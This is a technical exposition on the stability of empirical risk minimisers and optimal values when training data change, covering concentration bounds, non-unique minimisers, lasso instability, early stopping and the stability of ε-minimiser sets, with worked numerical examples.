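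*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) proves a version of this rule for the lowest expected loss. When the data distribution starts to move in a given direction, the lowest expected loss changes at the smallest of the rates at which the current minimisers' expected losses change. If there is no exact minimiser, the smallest rate is replaced by the infimum of the rates over ε-minimisers, in the limit as ε tends to zero, as *On rates of convergence for sample average approximations without smoothness* describes.

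Adding the penalty 0.05w² removes the kink in v. The minimiser still stays at 0 until t = ½, but it then moves away at a constant speed instead of jumping, so its path has a corner. The slope of v equals D at the minimiser and therefore changes continuously. This explains Still's rule of thumb that the value in such problems can have one more derivative than the minimiser, because differentiating the value once gives an expression in the minimiser.

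### The second-order term

If the losses are twice differentiable, the next term in the expansion comes from differentiating D(w_t). Let g be the gradient of D at the old minimiser w, and let H be the Hessian of F_S there, the matrix of its second derivatives. Suppose H is positive definite. The minimiser at stage t satisfies

∇F_S(w_t) + t∇D(w_t) = 0,

and differentiating this at t = 0 shows that the minimiser sets off with velocity −H⁻¹g. The slope of v then changes at the rate −gᵀH⁻¹g, so

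**V(S') − V(S) ≈ D(w) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g.**

The correction is never positive, because refitting can only lower the objective. Since g is of order 1/n, the correction is of order 1/n². If the second derivatives of the losses are Lipschitz, the remaining error is of order 1/n³. In the running example, g = −0.002 and H = 0.1, so the correction is −0.00002. The formula is exact in this example, as it is whenever F_S is quadratic and D is linear.

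The ridge regression example, where a copy of the common record replaced the odd one, is a less special case. With the loss ½(wx − y)², the objective's lowest value falls from about 0.251231 to 0.25, a change of −1231.16 millionths. The first-order estimate D(w) is −1224.84 millionths, which is off by about half a per cent. Adding the second-order correction of −6.28 millionths brings the estimate to −1231.12.

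After refitting, an analyst can also average D(w) and D(w'), which here gives −1231.17. This is the trapezium rule applied to the integral of D(w_t), and for sufficiently smooth losses its error is also of order 1/n³. It needs no Hessian, but the new value is already known by then, so the average is mainly useful for checking the computation.

### Concentration around the mean

Suppose the records are independent random draws and every loss lies between 0 and M. No single record can then change V(S) by more than M/n, and a function of many independent variables with this property rarely strays far from its mean. McDiarmid's inequality makes this precise. If changing the ith variable changes the function by at most c_i, the probability that the function exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/Σc_i²). For the optimal value, Σc_i² = M²/n, and so

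**P(V(S) − E V(S) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/M²).**

The same bound holds for deviations below the mean. With M = 1 and n = 10,000, the probability of exceeding the mean by 0.02 is at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003.

Hsu (2024) gives a short proof in *McDiarmid's Inequality*. The records are revealed one at a time, and Y_i is the change in the expected value of V(S) when the ith is revealed. Given the earlier records, Y_i has mean zero and lies in an interval of length at most c_i. By Hoeffding's inequality, the conditional mean of exp(θY_i) is at most exp(θ²c_i²/8) for any θ > 0. Multiplying these factors gives a bound on the mean of exp(θ(V(S) − E V(S))), and Markov's inequality turns it into a bound on the probability. The best choice, θ = 4t/Σc_i², gives the exponent above.

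The result can be loose because the argument allows for the worst possible change at every record. Suppose the 1000 records of the running example are independent and equal +1 with probability 0.6. The minimiser always lies between −10 and 10, so replacing one record changes the optimal value by at most 0.02. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that the optimal value exceeds its mean by at least t is at most exp(−5t²), which is 0.82 for t = 0.2. But the standard deviation of the optimal value is only about 0.06, so such a deviation is rare.

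The mean in the inequality is the mean of V(S). It is generally lower than the lowest expected objective because the parameter is fitted to the sample rather than fixed in advance. In this example, the mean is −0.2048 and the lowest expected objective is −0.2. The size of the gap depends on the model. A model that can fit any set of labels has a lowest training error of 0 on every sample, so this error is perfectly concentrated but gives no information about the lowest expected error.

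Only one direction is easy. The lowest average training loss is at most the average loss of any fixed parameter, including one with the lowest expected loss. *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning* (2026) obtains the following bound: with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˣ, the lowest average training loss exceeds the lowest expected loss by at most

σ√(2x/n) + bx/(3n),

where σ is the root mean square loss of a best parameter and b is an upper bound on the loss. If σ = 0.1, b = 1, n = 10,000 and x = 8, this is about 0.0043, compared with 0.02 from McDiarmid's inequality at the same probability. The size of the model does not enter.

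The optimal value of the training objective may also fluctuate less than the performance of the fitted model. *Slope heuristics and V-Fold model selection in heteroscedastic regression* (2015) compares the excess risk of a least-squares fit within a fixed model with the empirical excess risk, which is the amount by which the lowest training loss falls below the training loss of the model's best parameter. Both concentrate around the same number, but the rate for the empirical excess risk is the square of the rate for the excess risk, so a 10% bound on the relative fluctuation of the excess risk corresponds to a bound of the order of 1% for the empirical one. This is likely because a small error in the location of a minimum has only a second-order effect on the function's value, which is also the reason behind the envelope theorem.

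### What the value leaves open about the minimiser

The minimiser can move far even when the optimal value changes little, as the lasso and the median show. It can also stay in place when the optimal value changes a lot. For example, when the delivery time of 10 days becomes 5, the lowest average absolute error falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but the median stays at 3.

What limits the movement, when there is curvature, is the gap F_S(w') − V(S). Since F_S(w') = V(S') − D(w'), this gap is

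F_S(w') − V(S) = [V(S') − V(S)] − D(w'),

and the change in value alone does not determine it. For the median of the parcels, both numbers are −1 and the difference is zero. In the lasso example the change in value is 0.001 and D(w') is 0, so the new coefficient is only 0.001 worse than the old one on the original sample, although it lies a distance of 1 away.

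## Convex problems with more than one minimiser

A convex objective that is not strongly convex may have many minimisers. Even when it has only one, a small change in the data can move that minimiser far.

For a simple example, take the loss zw, where each record z is +1 or −1 and w ranges over the interval from −1 to 1 with no penalty. The objective is w times the mean of the records. It is linear in w, so the minimiser is −1 if the mean is positive and 1 if it is negative. Suppose 501 of 1001 records are +1 and the other 500 are −1, so that the minimiser is −1. Replacing one +1 by −1 changes the mean from 1/1001 to −1/1001 and moves the minimiser from −1 to 1. The minimum value of the objective is −1/1001 both before and after. If the penalty 0.05w² were added to the objective, the same replacement would move the minimiser by about 0.02 instead of 2.

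As with the median, a larger sample makes this rarer but does not rule it out. Suppose the signs are fair coin tosses and a fresh toss replaces one of the 1001 records. The minimiser flips only if the other 1000 records are tied and the new toss differs from the old one, which has probability 0.013. With a hundred times as many records, the probability is a tenth of that. If instead each record is +1 with probability 0.6, the probability of a flip with 1001 records is about 2 in 100 billion.

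The same contrast holds for any finite set of classifiers when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) studied the probability that replacing one training record with a fresh draw changes the fitted classifier's loss on that draw. They proved that this probability falls exponentially with the sample size m if a single classifier has the lowest expected loss, and conjectured that it falls no faster than m^(−1/2) if several classifiers share the lowest expected loss. In *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Rubinstein and Simma (2010) proved the conjecture and a matching upper bound, so the probability is of order m^(−1/2) in this case.

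In the proof for two equally good classifiers, the fitted classifier is one of the two with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. Only the records on which they disagree affect the choice between them, and each such record favours either one with probability ½. The difference between their training errors therefore behaves like the score in a coin-tossing game, which is within one toss of a tie with probability of order m^(−1/2). Rubinstein and Simma see this as an argument for feature selection, since irrelevant features can produce several equally good classifiers.

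### Minimisers that go to infinity

In the coin-toss example, the interval limited the minimiser's movement to 2. Without such a limit, the minimiser can move arbitrarily far. The objective ½(εw − 1)², whose lowest value jumps at ε = 0, has its minimiser at 1/ε, so changing the feature ε from 0.001 to 0.0005 moves the minimiser from 1000 to 2000. At w = 0 the slope is −ε and the curvature is ε², which puts the minimiser at distance ε/ε² from zero. This distance grows as ε shrinks because the curvature vanishes faster than the slope.

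Changing a single record can move the minimiser arbitrarily far, whatever the sample size. Suppose the loss is ½(wx − y)² and all n records have feature x = 0 and target y = 1, so that every w is a minimiser. If one record's feature changes to ε ≠ 0, the only minimiser is w = 1/ε, which grows without bound as ε approaches 0. The minimum average loss falls only from ½ to ½(1 − 1/n).

A penalty keeps the minimiser bounded as ε tends to 0. Adding (λ/2)w² to ½(εw − 1)² moves the minimiser from 1/ε to ε/(ε² + λ), which is never more than 1/(2√λ) and tends to 0 as ε does.

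### The minimiser set and the selected minimiser

When a problem has several minimisers, the fitted parameter can move because the set of minimisers has changed or because the selection rule selects a different member. For example, suppose we fit least squares to two records, both with features (1, 0) and target 1. With the loss ½(x·w − y)², the objective is ½(w_1 − 1)², and its minimisers form the line w_1 = 1. The minimum-norm rule selects the point (1, 0).

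Now the second record changes to features (1, δ) and target 1 + c. A parameter fits both records exactly only if w_1 = 1 and w_1 + δw_2 = 1 + c, so the only minimiser is (1, c/δ). With δ = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the selected solution moves from (1, 0) to (1, 10). With δ = 0.005 and the same c, it moves to (1, 20), and in both cases the minimum of the objective stays at 0.

The point (1, 10) was already a minimiser before the change. The new record only removed all the other minimisers, including the one the minimum-norm rule had selected. With a rule that selected (1, 10) from the line, the chosen minimiser would not have moved.

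The minimum-norm rule is well behaved if only a target changes. Raising the second target to 1.1 and leaving its features at (1, 0) shifts the line to w_1 = 1.05, and the selected solution moves by 0.05. In general, let λ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian. If one target changes by c and the features x of that record stay the same, the minimum-norm solution moves by at most

**|c|‖x‖/(λn).**

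This follows from the gradient lemma, because both minimum-norm solutions lie in the span of the feature vectors, where the objective is λ-strongly convex, and the gradient of D has length |c|‖x‖/n. In the example λ = 1, and the bound is exactly 0.05. Changing the feature from 0 to δ has a much larger effect because it adds a second direction to the span. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue then falls from 1 to about δ²/4, which is 0.000025 for δ = 0.01.

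The selected point can also jump when the set of minimisers hardly moves. Suppose w_1 estimates the mean of the records and w_2 has no effect on the loss. The minimisers then form a line, and a rule could select the point on it where w_2 equals the first record. Changing that record from 0 to 1 moves the line by 1/n and the selected point by more than 1. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen construct a smooth but nonconvex example of this kind to disprove a stability lemma that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. In their example, the loss on any record changes by at most 1/n, but the gradient of the loss on one test record changes by 2 − 1/n.

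Bounja and colleagues call movement of the set of minimisers intrinsic and warn against inferring that the set is stable because a regularised fit is. For example, the ridge solution for the two records depends continuously on the data for every fixed λ > 0. But when the second record changes to features (1, 0.01) and target 1.1, the second coefficient rises from 0 to 0.03 if λ = 0.01, to 2.0 if λ = 0.0001 and to 9.6 if λ = 0.000001. As λ tends to 0, the coefficient approaches 10, its value in the minimum-norm solution.

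### Distance between sets

The distance between two sets depends on which set one measures from. Attouch and Wets define the excess of a set C over a set D as the largest distance from a point of C to the nearest point of D. The excess of D over C may be very different, as the following examples show.

| Change | Old minimisers | New minimisers | Excess of new over old | Excess of old over new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
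| One sign flipped, loss zw on [−1, 1] | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second least-squares record changed | The line w_1 = 1 | (1, c/δ) | 0 | Infinite |
| Feature changed from 0 to ε < 1/R, loss ½(εw − 1)² on [−R, R] | The whole interval | R | 0 | 2R |

An excess of zero in the fourth column means that every new minimiser was already a minimiser before the change. The parameter the analyst selected may still be far from the new set, and that distance depends on the last column. Undoing the change swaps the values in the two columns.

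Set-valued stability usually concerns how far the new minimisers lie from the old set. The minimiser set is upper semicontinuous at S if, whenever a sequence of samples approaches S and their minimisers converge to a point, that point minimises F_S. The set may therefore shrink suddenly, as the line did, but any limit of new minimisers must lie in the old set.

This requirement is weak. Suppose c = √δ in the least-squares example. As δ tends to 0, the second record approaches the first, but the minimiser (1, 1/√δ) goes to infinity. Because the minimiser has no limit, the definition does not restrict it. Bounja and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a boundedness condition.

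### Bounded minimisers and Mosco convergence

Their main theorem concerns convex, lower semicontinuous objectives on a Hilbert space, an inner-product space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Let F_1, F_2, ... be the objectives for a sequence of samples that approaches S. If the minimisers of all the F_k lie in one fixed ball from some index on, and the F_k converge to F_S in Mosco's sense, then the minimiser set is upper semicontinuous and the lowest values converge to V(S).

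Mosco convergence uses weak convergence. A sequence u_k converges weakly to u if the inner product of u_k with every fixed vector converges to that of u. In finitely many dimensions this is ordinary convergence. The definition has two parts:

- If u_k converges weakly to u, then F_S(u) is at most the lower limit of F_k(u_k).
- For every u, some sequence u_k converges to u in the ordinary sense, and the upper limit of F_k(u_k) is at most F_S(u).

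The first part prevents the changed objectives from having low values that disappear in the limit. The second ensures that they get as low as F_S near each minimiser of F_S.

The proof again compares minimisers. Let u_k minimise F_k. These points are bounded, so some subsequence converges weakly to a point u, and by the first part F_S(u) is at most the lower limit of F_k(u_k) along that subsequence. Now take a minimiser of F_S and the sequence v_k that the second part provides for it. Because u_k minimises F_k, we have F_k(u_k) ≤ F_k(v_k), so the upper limit of F_k(u_k) is at most V(S). Since V(S) ≤ F_S(u), all these quantities are equal, and u minimises F_S.

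Neither condition is enough alone. As ε tends to 0, the objectives ½(εw − 1)² converge in Mosco's sense to the constant ½, but their minimisers 1/ε are unbounded, and their minimum value is 0 for every ε ≠ 0 while the limit's is ½.

For the other failure, take infinitely many features and restrict the parameters to norm at most 1. Let the kth sample be a single record with target 1, whose kth feature is 1 and whose other features are 0. The only minimiser of its objective F_k is the vector e_k, with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, and the lowest value is 0. For any fixed w, the kth coordinate tends to 0 as k grows, so F_k(w) tends to ½. The minimisers stay bounded, but the lowest value again jumps from 0 to ½ in the limit. Mosco convergence fails because e_k converges weakly to 0, where the limiting objective is ½, although F_k(e_k) is 0 for every k.

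In an ordinary regression with finitely many parameters and finite convex losses, the only condition left to check is that the minimisers stay bounded, because convex functions that converge at every point in this setting also converge uniformly on bounded sets, which implies Mosco convergence. A penalty or a bounded parameter set can keep the minimisers bounded.

Even together, the two conditions allow a limit problem that barely constrains the parameter. On the interval [−R, R], the minimiser of ½(εw − 1)² is R for every small ε > 0, but at ε = 0 every point of the interval is a minimiser. Bounja and colleagues use this example to motivate Mosco convergence, but Mosco convergence holds in this example too.

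### Rates from quadratic growth

Unlike upper semicontinuity, quadratic growth gives a rate. If F_S has quadratic growth with constant λ and D lies between −η and η, the distance from a new minimiser to M(S) is at most 2√(η/λ), the same bound as before. Bounja and colleagues prove this with the bound on D required only on a ball that contains both minimiser sets. Their proof uses only one point from each set, so the result also covers least-squares problems whose minimisers fill a whole line.

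Lipschitz losses again give a faster rate. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen assume that every loss is L-Lipschitz and that the objectives for all samples have quadratic growth with the same λ. Let u be any old minimiser, v the nearest new minimiser, and d the distance between them. The growth of the new objective gives

(λ/2)d² ≤ F_S'(u) − F_S'(v).

The right-hand side equals F_S(u) − F_S(v) + D(u) − D(v). Since u minimises F_S, the first difference is at most zero. As D is Lipschitz with constant 2L/n,

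(λ/2)d² ≤ F_S'(u) − V(S') ≤ D(u) − D(v) ≤ (2L/n)d.

Comparing the two ends, and then substituting the distance into the last term, proves the two bounds quoted earlier:

**d ≤ 4L/(λn)** and **F_S'(u) − V(S') ≤ 8L²/(λn²).**

The proof does not need convexity. If there is no nearest minimiser, points whose distances from u approach the infimum serve equally well.

Because λ is the same for all samples, exchanging S and S' in the proof also bounds the distance from each new minimiser to the old set. Neither set can then shrink suddenly the way the line did in the least-squares example, where the growth constant fell from 1 to about 0.000025. The new objective at the old solution (1, 0) is c²/4 = 0.0025, so the new growth constant only limits the distance to the new solution to √(2 × 0.0025/0.000025), or about 14. The actual distance is 10.

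The assumptions also limit the parameter space. If there is no separate regulariser, F_S is itself L-Lipschitz, so at distance d from M(S) it exceeds V(S) by at most Ld. Under the growth condition, the excess is at least (λ/2)d². Every allowed parameter therefore lies within 2L/λ of M(S), for every sample S.

### What the minimum-norm rule adds

A bound on the distance between sets does not directly bound the movement of a selected point. For the minimum-norm rule, Attouch and Wets supply the missing step in a result about projections onto convex sets, since the minimum-norm solution is the projection of the origin onto M(S). Let p and q be the points of smallest norm in two closed convex sets, and suppose every point of each set lies within h of the other. Then

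‖p − q‖² ≤ h(‖p‖ + ‖q‖).

To prove this, take a point s of the first set within h of q. Since p is the point of smallest norm in that set, p·(s − p) ≥ 0, so p·(q − p) ≥ −h‖p‖. Similarly, q·(p − q) ≥ −h‖q‖. Adding the two inequalities gives the result.

Under the assumptions of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen h is at most 4L/(λn). If M(S) and M(S') are convex and their minimum-norm points have norm at most B, replacing one record therefore moves the minimum-norm solution by at most

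√(8BL/(λn)).

With L = 1, λ = 0.1, n = 1000 and B = 10, the sets of minimisers are within 0.04 of each other, but the bound on how far the selected solution moves is 0.89.

For sets in general, the square root is unavoidable. The line segment from (1, 0) to (1, 0.0995) and the one from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.0995) lie within 0.01 of each other, but their points of smallest norm, (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.0995), are 0.1 apart. Attouch and Wets give a similar example. These examples specify the sets directly instead of deriving them from training records, so they do not rule out a faster rate when one record changes.

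### Other growth exponents

F_S need not grow quadratically away from M(S). Suppose it exceeds V(S) by at least c times the pth power of the distance to M(S), and let w' be a new minimiser at distance d from this set. For L-Lipschitz losses, the comparison inequality gives cd^p ≤ (2L/n)d, so d is at most of order n^(-1/(p-1)) when p > 1. For losses between 0 and M, it gives cd^p ≤ 2M/n, so d is at most of order n^(-1/p).

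| Growth of the old objective | Lipschitz losses | Bounded losses |
|---|---|---|
| cd | 0 once n > 2L/c | 1/n |
| cd² | 1/n | n^(−1/2) |
| cd³ | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) |
| cd⁴ | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/4) |

In the first row, the minimum is a sharp point, like the tip of a V. The median of 700 zeros and 300 ones is 0, and the average absolute error rises from there with a slope of at least 0.4. Replacing one record changes the slope by at most 0.002, so no single replacement can move the median. The objective has no curvature between the data points, but its minimiser is usually more stable than that of a strongly convex objective.

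The example with which Attouch and Wets showed that the square root cannot be improved has a version for every p, so the other exponents are also the best possible in general. For small θ > 0 it consists of the convex functions

θ^(p−1)|w| + |w|^p/p and θ^(p−1)|w − θ| + |w|^p/p.

The two functions differ by a height of at most θ^p, and their difference has slope 2θ^(p−1) between their minimisers, 0 and θ. The distance between the minimisers, θ, is therefore of the order of the pth root of the height and of the (p − 1)th root of the slope, as in the table.

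An objective can grow with different exponents in different directions. Escande (2023), in *On the Concentration of the Minimizers of Empirical Risks*, gives the lasso with redundant features as an example. The lasso objective grows quadratically in directions that change the predictions and linearly in directions that change only the penalty.

### Sparse methods

When two features are interchangeable, a sparse method keeps one of them, and a single record can determine which one. Suppose 999 records have features (1, 1) and target 1, and one record has features (0, 0) and target 0. With the loss ½(x·w − y)² and penalty 0.1(|w_1| + |w_2|), the lasso objective is minimised by every pair of nonnegative coefficients that add up to about 0.9. The sparse solutions are the ends of this segment, (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9).

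If the blank record's features change to (0, 1), its loss becomes w_2²/2. On the segment of old minimisers, this loss is zero only at the end (0.9, 0), which becomes the only minimiser. If the features change to (1, 0) instead, the only minimiser is (0, 0.9). Either way, the new minimiser was already in the old set, as in the least-squares example. If the lasso had selected (0, 0.9) from the segment, the change to (0, 1) would move its prediction at those features from 0.9 to 0, even with a million records.

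Xu, Caramanis and Mannor base their proof for the lasso on such duplicated features. They begin with the sample and the test features that give the lasso its largest possible error on a target of zero. They then copy every feature and add a record whose target is zero. In this record, the first set of features is zero and the second set equals the test features. With this record in the sample, the lasso can put all its weight on the first set and make no error on the record. Without it, putting all the weight on the second set is also optimal and gives the largest possible error on the record. The uniform stability constant is therefore at least this error, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

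The proof assumes the selection rule picks an unfavourable minimiser, but a better rule could reduce the change in the prediction by at most a factor of two. In the example above, the two coefficients add up to 0.9, so at least one of them is 0.45 or more under any rule. Giving the blank record a 1 in that position changes that record's prediction by at least 0.45.

This does not contradict the bound of 4L/(λn), because the growth constant λ here is of order 1/n. Once the blank record has features (0, 1), moving away from (0.9, 0) along the old segment raises the objective by only w_2²/2000, so the growth constant in that direction is 0.0005, or 1/(2n). The bound therefore does not shrink as n grows.

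*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extends the conclusion from the lasso to sparse algorithms in general, showing that no algorithm can be both sparse and stable. In the example, adding 0.05‖w‖² to the lasso objective makes the solution stable but no longer sparse. The solution is now unique and gives both features a coefficient of about 0.43. Changing the blank record to features (0, 1) lowers the second coefficient by only about 0.002.

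Uniform stability must hold on every possible sample, including ones with duplicated features, so the theorem does not imply that the lasso is unstable on every dataset. *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* (2013) gives sufficient conditions for the lasso to be robust to small changes in the data. In the example, it would be enough for the two features to differ substantially on a tenth of the records. The average squared loss would then be strongly convex, with a constant that does not depend on n, and replacing one record with another of bounded size would move the coefficients by an amount of order 1/n.

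## Training stopped before the minimum

The bounds so far compare exact minimisers, but training usually stops at a parameter whose objective value is slightly above the minimum. Suppose it stops at an ε-minimiser u on the sample S and at an ε-minimiser u' on the neighbouring sample S'. If we know only ε, a bound on the distance between u and u' has to cover the pair of ε-minimisers, one for each sample, that lie furthest apart.

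### The square-root term

If F_S is λ-strongly convex, then (λ/2)‖u − w_S‖² ≤ F_S(u) − V(S) ≤ ε, so u lies within √(2ε/λ) of w_S. Likewise, u' lies within √(2ε/λ) of w_S'. For L-Lipschitz losses the exact minimisers are at most 2L/(λn) apart, and so

**‖u' − u‖ ≤ 2L/(λn) + 2√(2ε/λ).**

The square-root term does not shrink as n grows, so the sum is of order 1/n only if ε is of order L²/(λn²). The square-root term is no larger than the other term when

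**ε ≤ L²/(2λn²).**

With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1000, this limit is 0.000005. In the running example, with the loss zw and the penalty 0.05w², the ε-minimisers at this tolerance are the numbers from −2.01 to −1.99 before the replacement and from −1.99 to −1.97 after it. An ε-minimiser from before the replacement and one from after it can therefore be 0.04 apart, while the exact minimisers are 0.02 apart. At a tolerance of 0.001, the distance can reach 0.30.

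No better bound is possible from ε alone. For a quadratic objective, two ε-minimisers can be 2√(2ε/λ) apart even if no record has changed.

Since the losses are L-Lipschitz, stopping early changes the loss on any record by at most L√(2ε/λ). This term also appears in bounds on the error on new data. In *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021), Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy multiply it by log n and by a factor that depends on the confidence level. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen remove both factors.

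For smooth objectives, the gradient is easier to check than the gap, because the gap involves the unknown minimum. By the gradient lemma, if training on both samples stops once the gradient norm is at most g, the results are at most 2L/(λn) + 2g/λ apart. The second term is no larger than the first when g ≤ L/n. In the running example, this means g must be at most 0.001, which gives the same intervals as before. With a million records, the limit would be 0.000001 for the gradient norm and 0.000000000005 for the gap. Single-precision arithmetic cannot resolve a gap that small, because near 0.2 its numbers are about 0.000000015 apart.

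### The cost of the required accuracy

For losses with kinks, a standard method is projected subgradient descent. At step t it moves from w_t against a subgradient g_t of the objective, with step size 2/(λ(t + 1)), and then projects the result back onto the permitted region. After T steps it returns an average of w_1, ..., w_T in which w_t has weight proportional to t. If no subgradient of the whole objective, including the penalty, is longer than G, then Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's guarantee is

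F_S(average) − V(S) ≤ 2G²/(λ(T + 1)).

To see why, let a_t be the squared distance from w_t to the minimiser. Expanding the square after one step and using strong convexity gives

F_S(w_t) − V(S) ≤ (λ/4)[(t − 1)a_t − (t + 1)a_{t+1}] + G²/(λ(t + 1)).

Multiplying by t and summing over the steps makes the terms in brackets cancel from one step to the next, leaving at most TG²/λ. Dividing by the sum of the weights, T(T + 1)/2, gives the guarantee, because the objective's value at a weighted average of points is at most the weighted average of its values at those points.

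The minimisers lie within L/λ of the origin. In this ball the penalty has slope at most L, so G is at most 2L. Reaching ε = L²/(2λn²) then takes about 16n² steps. For 1000 records that is 16 million steps, each using all the records, or 16 billion subgradients. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy also need on the order of n² steps, and they leave open whether fewer would suffice when the losses are not smooth.

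Smooth losses make the accuracy achievable with much less computation. Suppose the gradient of the objective is β-Lipschitz, meaning the objective's curvature never exceeds β. Gradient descent with step size 1/β then multiplies the gap by at most 1 − λ/β at each step. With λ = 0.1, β = 10 and an initial gap of 1, about 1220 steps bring the gap down to 0.000005. A million records would require about 2600 steps. The number of steps grows only like log n, though each step still uses the whole sample.

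### How far the set of ε-minimisers moves

Without strong convexity, two ε-minimisers can be very far apart, but the set of all ε-minimisers is more stable. Attouch and Wets proved in *Lipschitzian Stability of Epsilon-Approximate Solutions in Convex Optimization* (1987) that in convex problems this set moves at most in proportion to the perturbation. In the version they published in 1993, they added a similar result for level sets, the sets on which a function is below a given value.

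Theorem 7.69 in Rockafellar and Wets's book *Variational Analysis* gives an explicit constant, which Chan and Mar (2015), in *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization*, quote and apply. Let f and g be lower semicontinuous convex functions of finitely many variables. Suppose each has a minimiser within r_0 of the origin and a lowest value of at least −r_0. Then for every r > r_0 and every ε > 0,

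**distance between the ε-minimiser sets ≤ (1 + 4r/ε) × distance between f and g.**

Both distances are measured only from points in the ball of radius r around the origin. The distance between two sets is the smallest h such that every point of either set in the ball lies within h of the other set. The distance between two functions f and g compares their epigraphs, the regions on and above their graphs. Apart from a cut-off for values below −r, it is the smallest η such that, for every x in the ball, g takes a value of at most f(x) + η somewhere within η of x, and the same holds with f and g swapped.

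This epigraph distance allows sideways shifts as well as vertical ones, which matters when constraints change. Suppose the objective is −w on [0, 1] and infinite elsewhere, and the interval then grows to [0, 1.01]. At w = 1.01 the old and new objectives differ by an infinite amount, but their epigraph distance is 0.01. If the constraints stay the same and D lies between −η and η on the ball, the epigraph distance is at most η.

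### The proof and a linear example

For a vertical change of this kind, the proof takes a few lines. Römisch and Wets (2007), in *Stability of ε-Approximate Solutions to Convex Stochastic Programs*, use the same convex combination. Let u be an ε-minimiser of F_S in the ball and v a minimiser of F_S' in the ball. The objective at u and the lowest value each change by at most η, so

F_S'(u) ≤ V(S') + ε + 2η.

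The point u may therefore miss the tolerance on the new sample by up to 2η. Now move from u towards v by the fraction t = 2η/(ε + 2η) of the way. By convexity, the objective at the resulting point p satisfies

F_S'(p) ≤ V(S') + (1 − t)(ε + 2η) = V(S') + ε,

so p is an ε-minimiser of the new objective. Since u and v are at most 2r apart, the distance from u to p is at most

**4rη/(ε + 2η) ≤ (4r/ε)η.**

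The additional 1 in the theorem accounts for sideways shifts. If the losses are L-Lipschitz, subtracting a constant from D makes η at most 2Lr/n, and the set moves by at most 8Lr²/(εn). For a fixed tolerance ε, this bound shrinks at the rate 1/n without requiring any curvature.

The earlier example with the linear loss zw on the interval from −1 to 1 illustrates the bound. Replacing one of 1001 records changes their mean from 1/1001 to −1/1001 and moves the exact minimiser from −1 to 1.

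| ε | ε-minimisers before | ε-minimisers after | Movement of the set | Bound 4rη/(ε + 2η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | −1 to 0.001 | −0.001 to 1 | 0.999 | 1.60 |
| 0.0001 | −1 to −0.8999 | 0.8999 to 1 | 1.8999 | 1.95 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At a tolerance of ε = 0.01, every permitted parameter has an empirical risk within ε of the minimum on both samples, so the set of near-minimisers does not move. As ε shrinks, this set becomes as unstable as the exact minimiser.

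A different mean attains the bound for a positive ε. Suppose 525 of 1000 records are +1 and 475 are −1, so the mean is 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the ε-minimisers again fill the whole interval. Changing one −1 to +1 raises the mean to 0.052, and the largest ε-minimiser falls from 1 to 0.923, so the set moves by 0.077. Since η is 0.002, the bound is 4 × 0.002/0.104, which is also 0.077.

### Why a particular ε-minimiser can still jump

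The theorem guarantees only that some new ε-minimiser lies near each old one. In the first row of the table, a training method could return −1 on both samples, or −1 on one and 1 on the other, and meet the tolerance of 0.01 either way.

One way to avoid unnecessary movement is to start the new training run at the old result u and stop immediately if u is still an ε-minimiser. In the earlier least-squares example, changing the second record moved the minimum-norm solution from (1, 0) to (1, 10). But the old solution's empirical risk is only 0.0025 above the new minimum, so it is still acceptable at a tolerance of 0.01. The drawback is that the result then depends on earlier samples as well as the current one.

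Another option is to return the ε-minimiser of smallest norm. If the sets of ε-minimisers before and after the data change are within h of each other, and their smallest norms are at most B, then the projection inequality for minimum-norm points implies that the returned point moves by at most √(2Bh). When h is of order 1/n, this bound is of order n^(−1/2).

### Convexity and unbounded sets

The convex combination in the proof is essential. Suppose there are only two classifiers, with 10 and 12 errors on 1000 records. At a tolerance of 0.002, both are ε-minimisers. If one record changes and the weaker classifier makes 13 errors, it drops out of the set. There is no classifier between the two to replace it, so the set moves by the full distance between them.

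*Stability and Error Analysis for Optimization and Generalized Equations* (Royset, 2020) proves a bound that still holds without convexity. If the epigraphs of two functions are η apart, the ε-minimisers of one lie within η of the δ-minimisers of the other, for any δ > ε + 2η. The result needs no convex combination because it increases the tolerance from ε to δ instead of moving the point. In the example, the weaker classifier is still within 0.003 of the best error rate.

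The theorem's restriction to a ball also matters. For the objective ½(w_1 − 1)² in two variables, the ε-minimisers form an infinitely long strip. The changed second record, with features (1, 0.01), turns this strip into a long but bounded ellipse, so the strip contains points arbitrarily far from the ellipse. *Minimizing irregular convex functions* (2010) shows that the ε-minimiser sets of a convex function bounded below are stable without this restriction exactly when every level set of the function has a bounded boundary. The objective here fails this condition because the strip's edges are two infinite lines.

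### Stochastic programs

Römisch and Wets apply the theorem to decisions under uncertainty. For example, a shop might choose how much to order before it knows the demand, and pay one unit for every unsold or missing item. It minimises the expected cost under an estimated distribution of demand, such as the empirical distribution of past records. Solvers usually return approximate solutions to such problems, so Römisch and Wets study the stability of ε-minimisers. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in expected cost over the decisions in a ball. For small enough ε, the ε-minimiser sets differ by at most 4r/ε times this distance, provided the distance is less than ε. This holds even if the sets of exact solutions are unbounded.

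For exact solutions, Römisch and Wets give a bound that depends on how fast the expected cost grows away from the solution set. Let ψ(τ) be the smallest increase in cost at distance τ or more from that set. If the distance η between the distributions is small enough, the new solutions lie within η + ψ⁻¹(2η) of the old ones. Under quadratic growth this is η + 2√(η/λ). Römisch and Wets note that explicit formulas for ψ are available only in special cases, whereas the bound for ε-minimisers does not use ψ.

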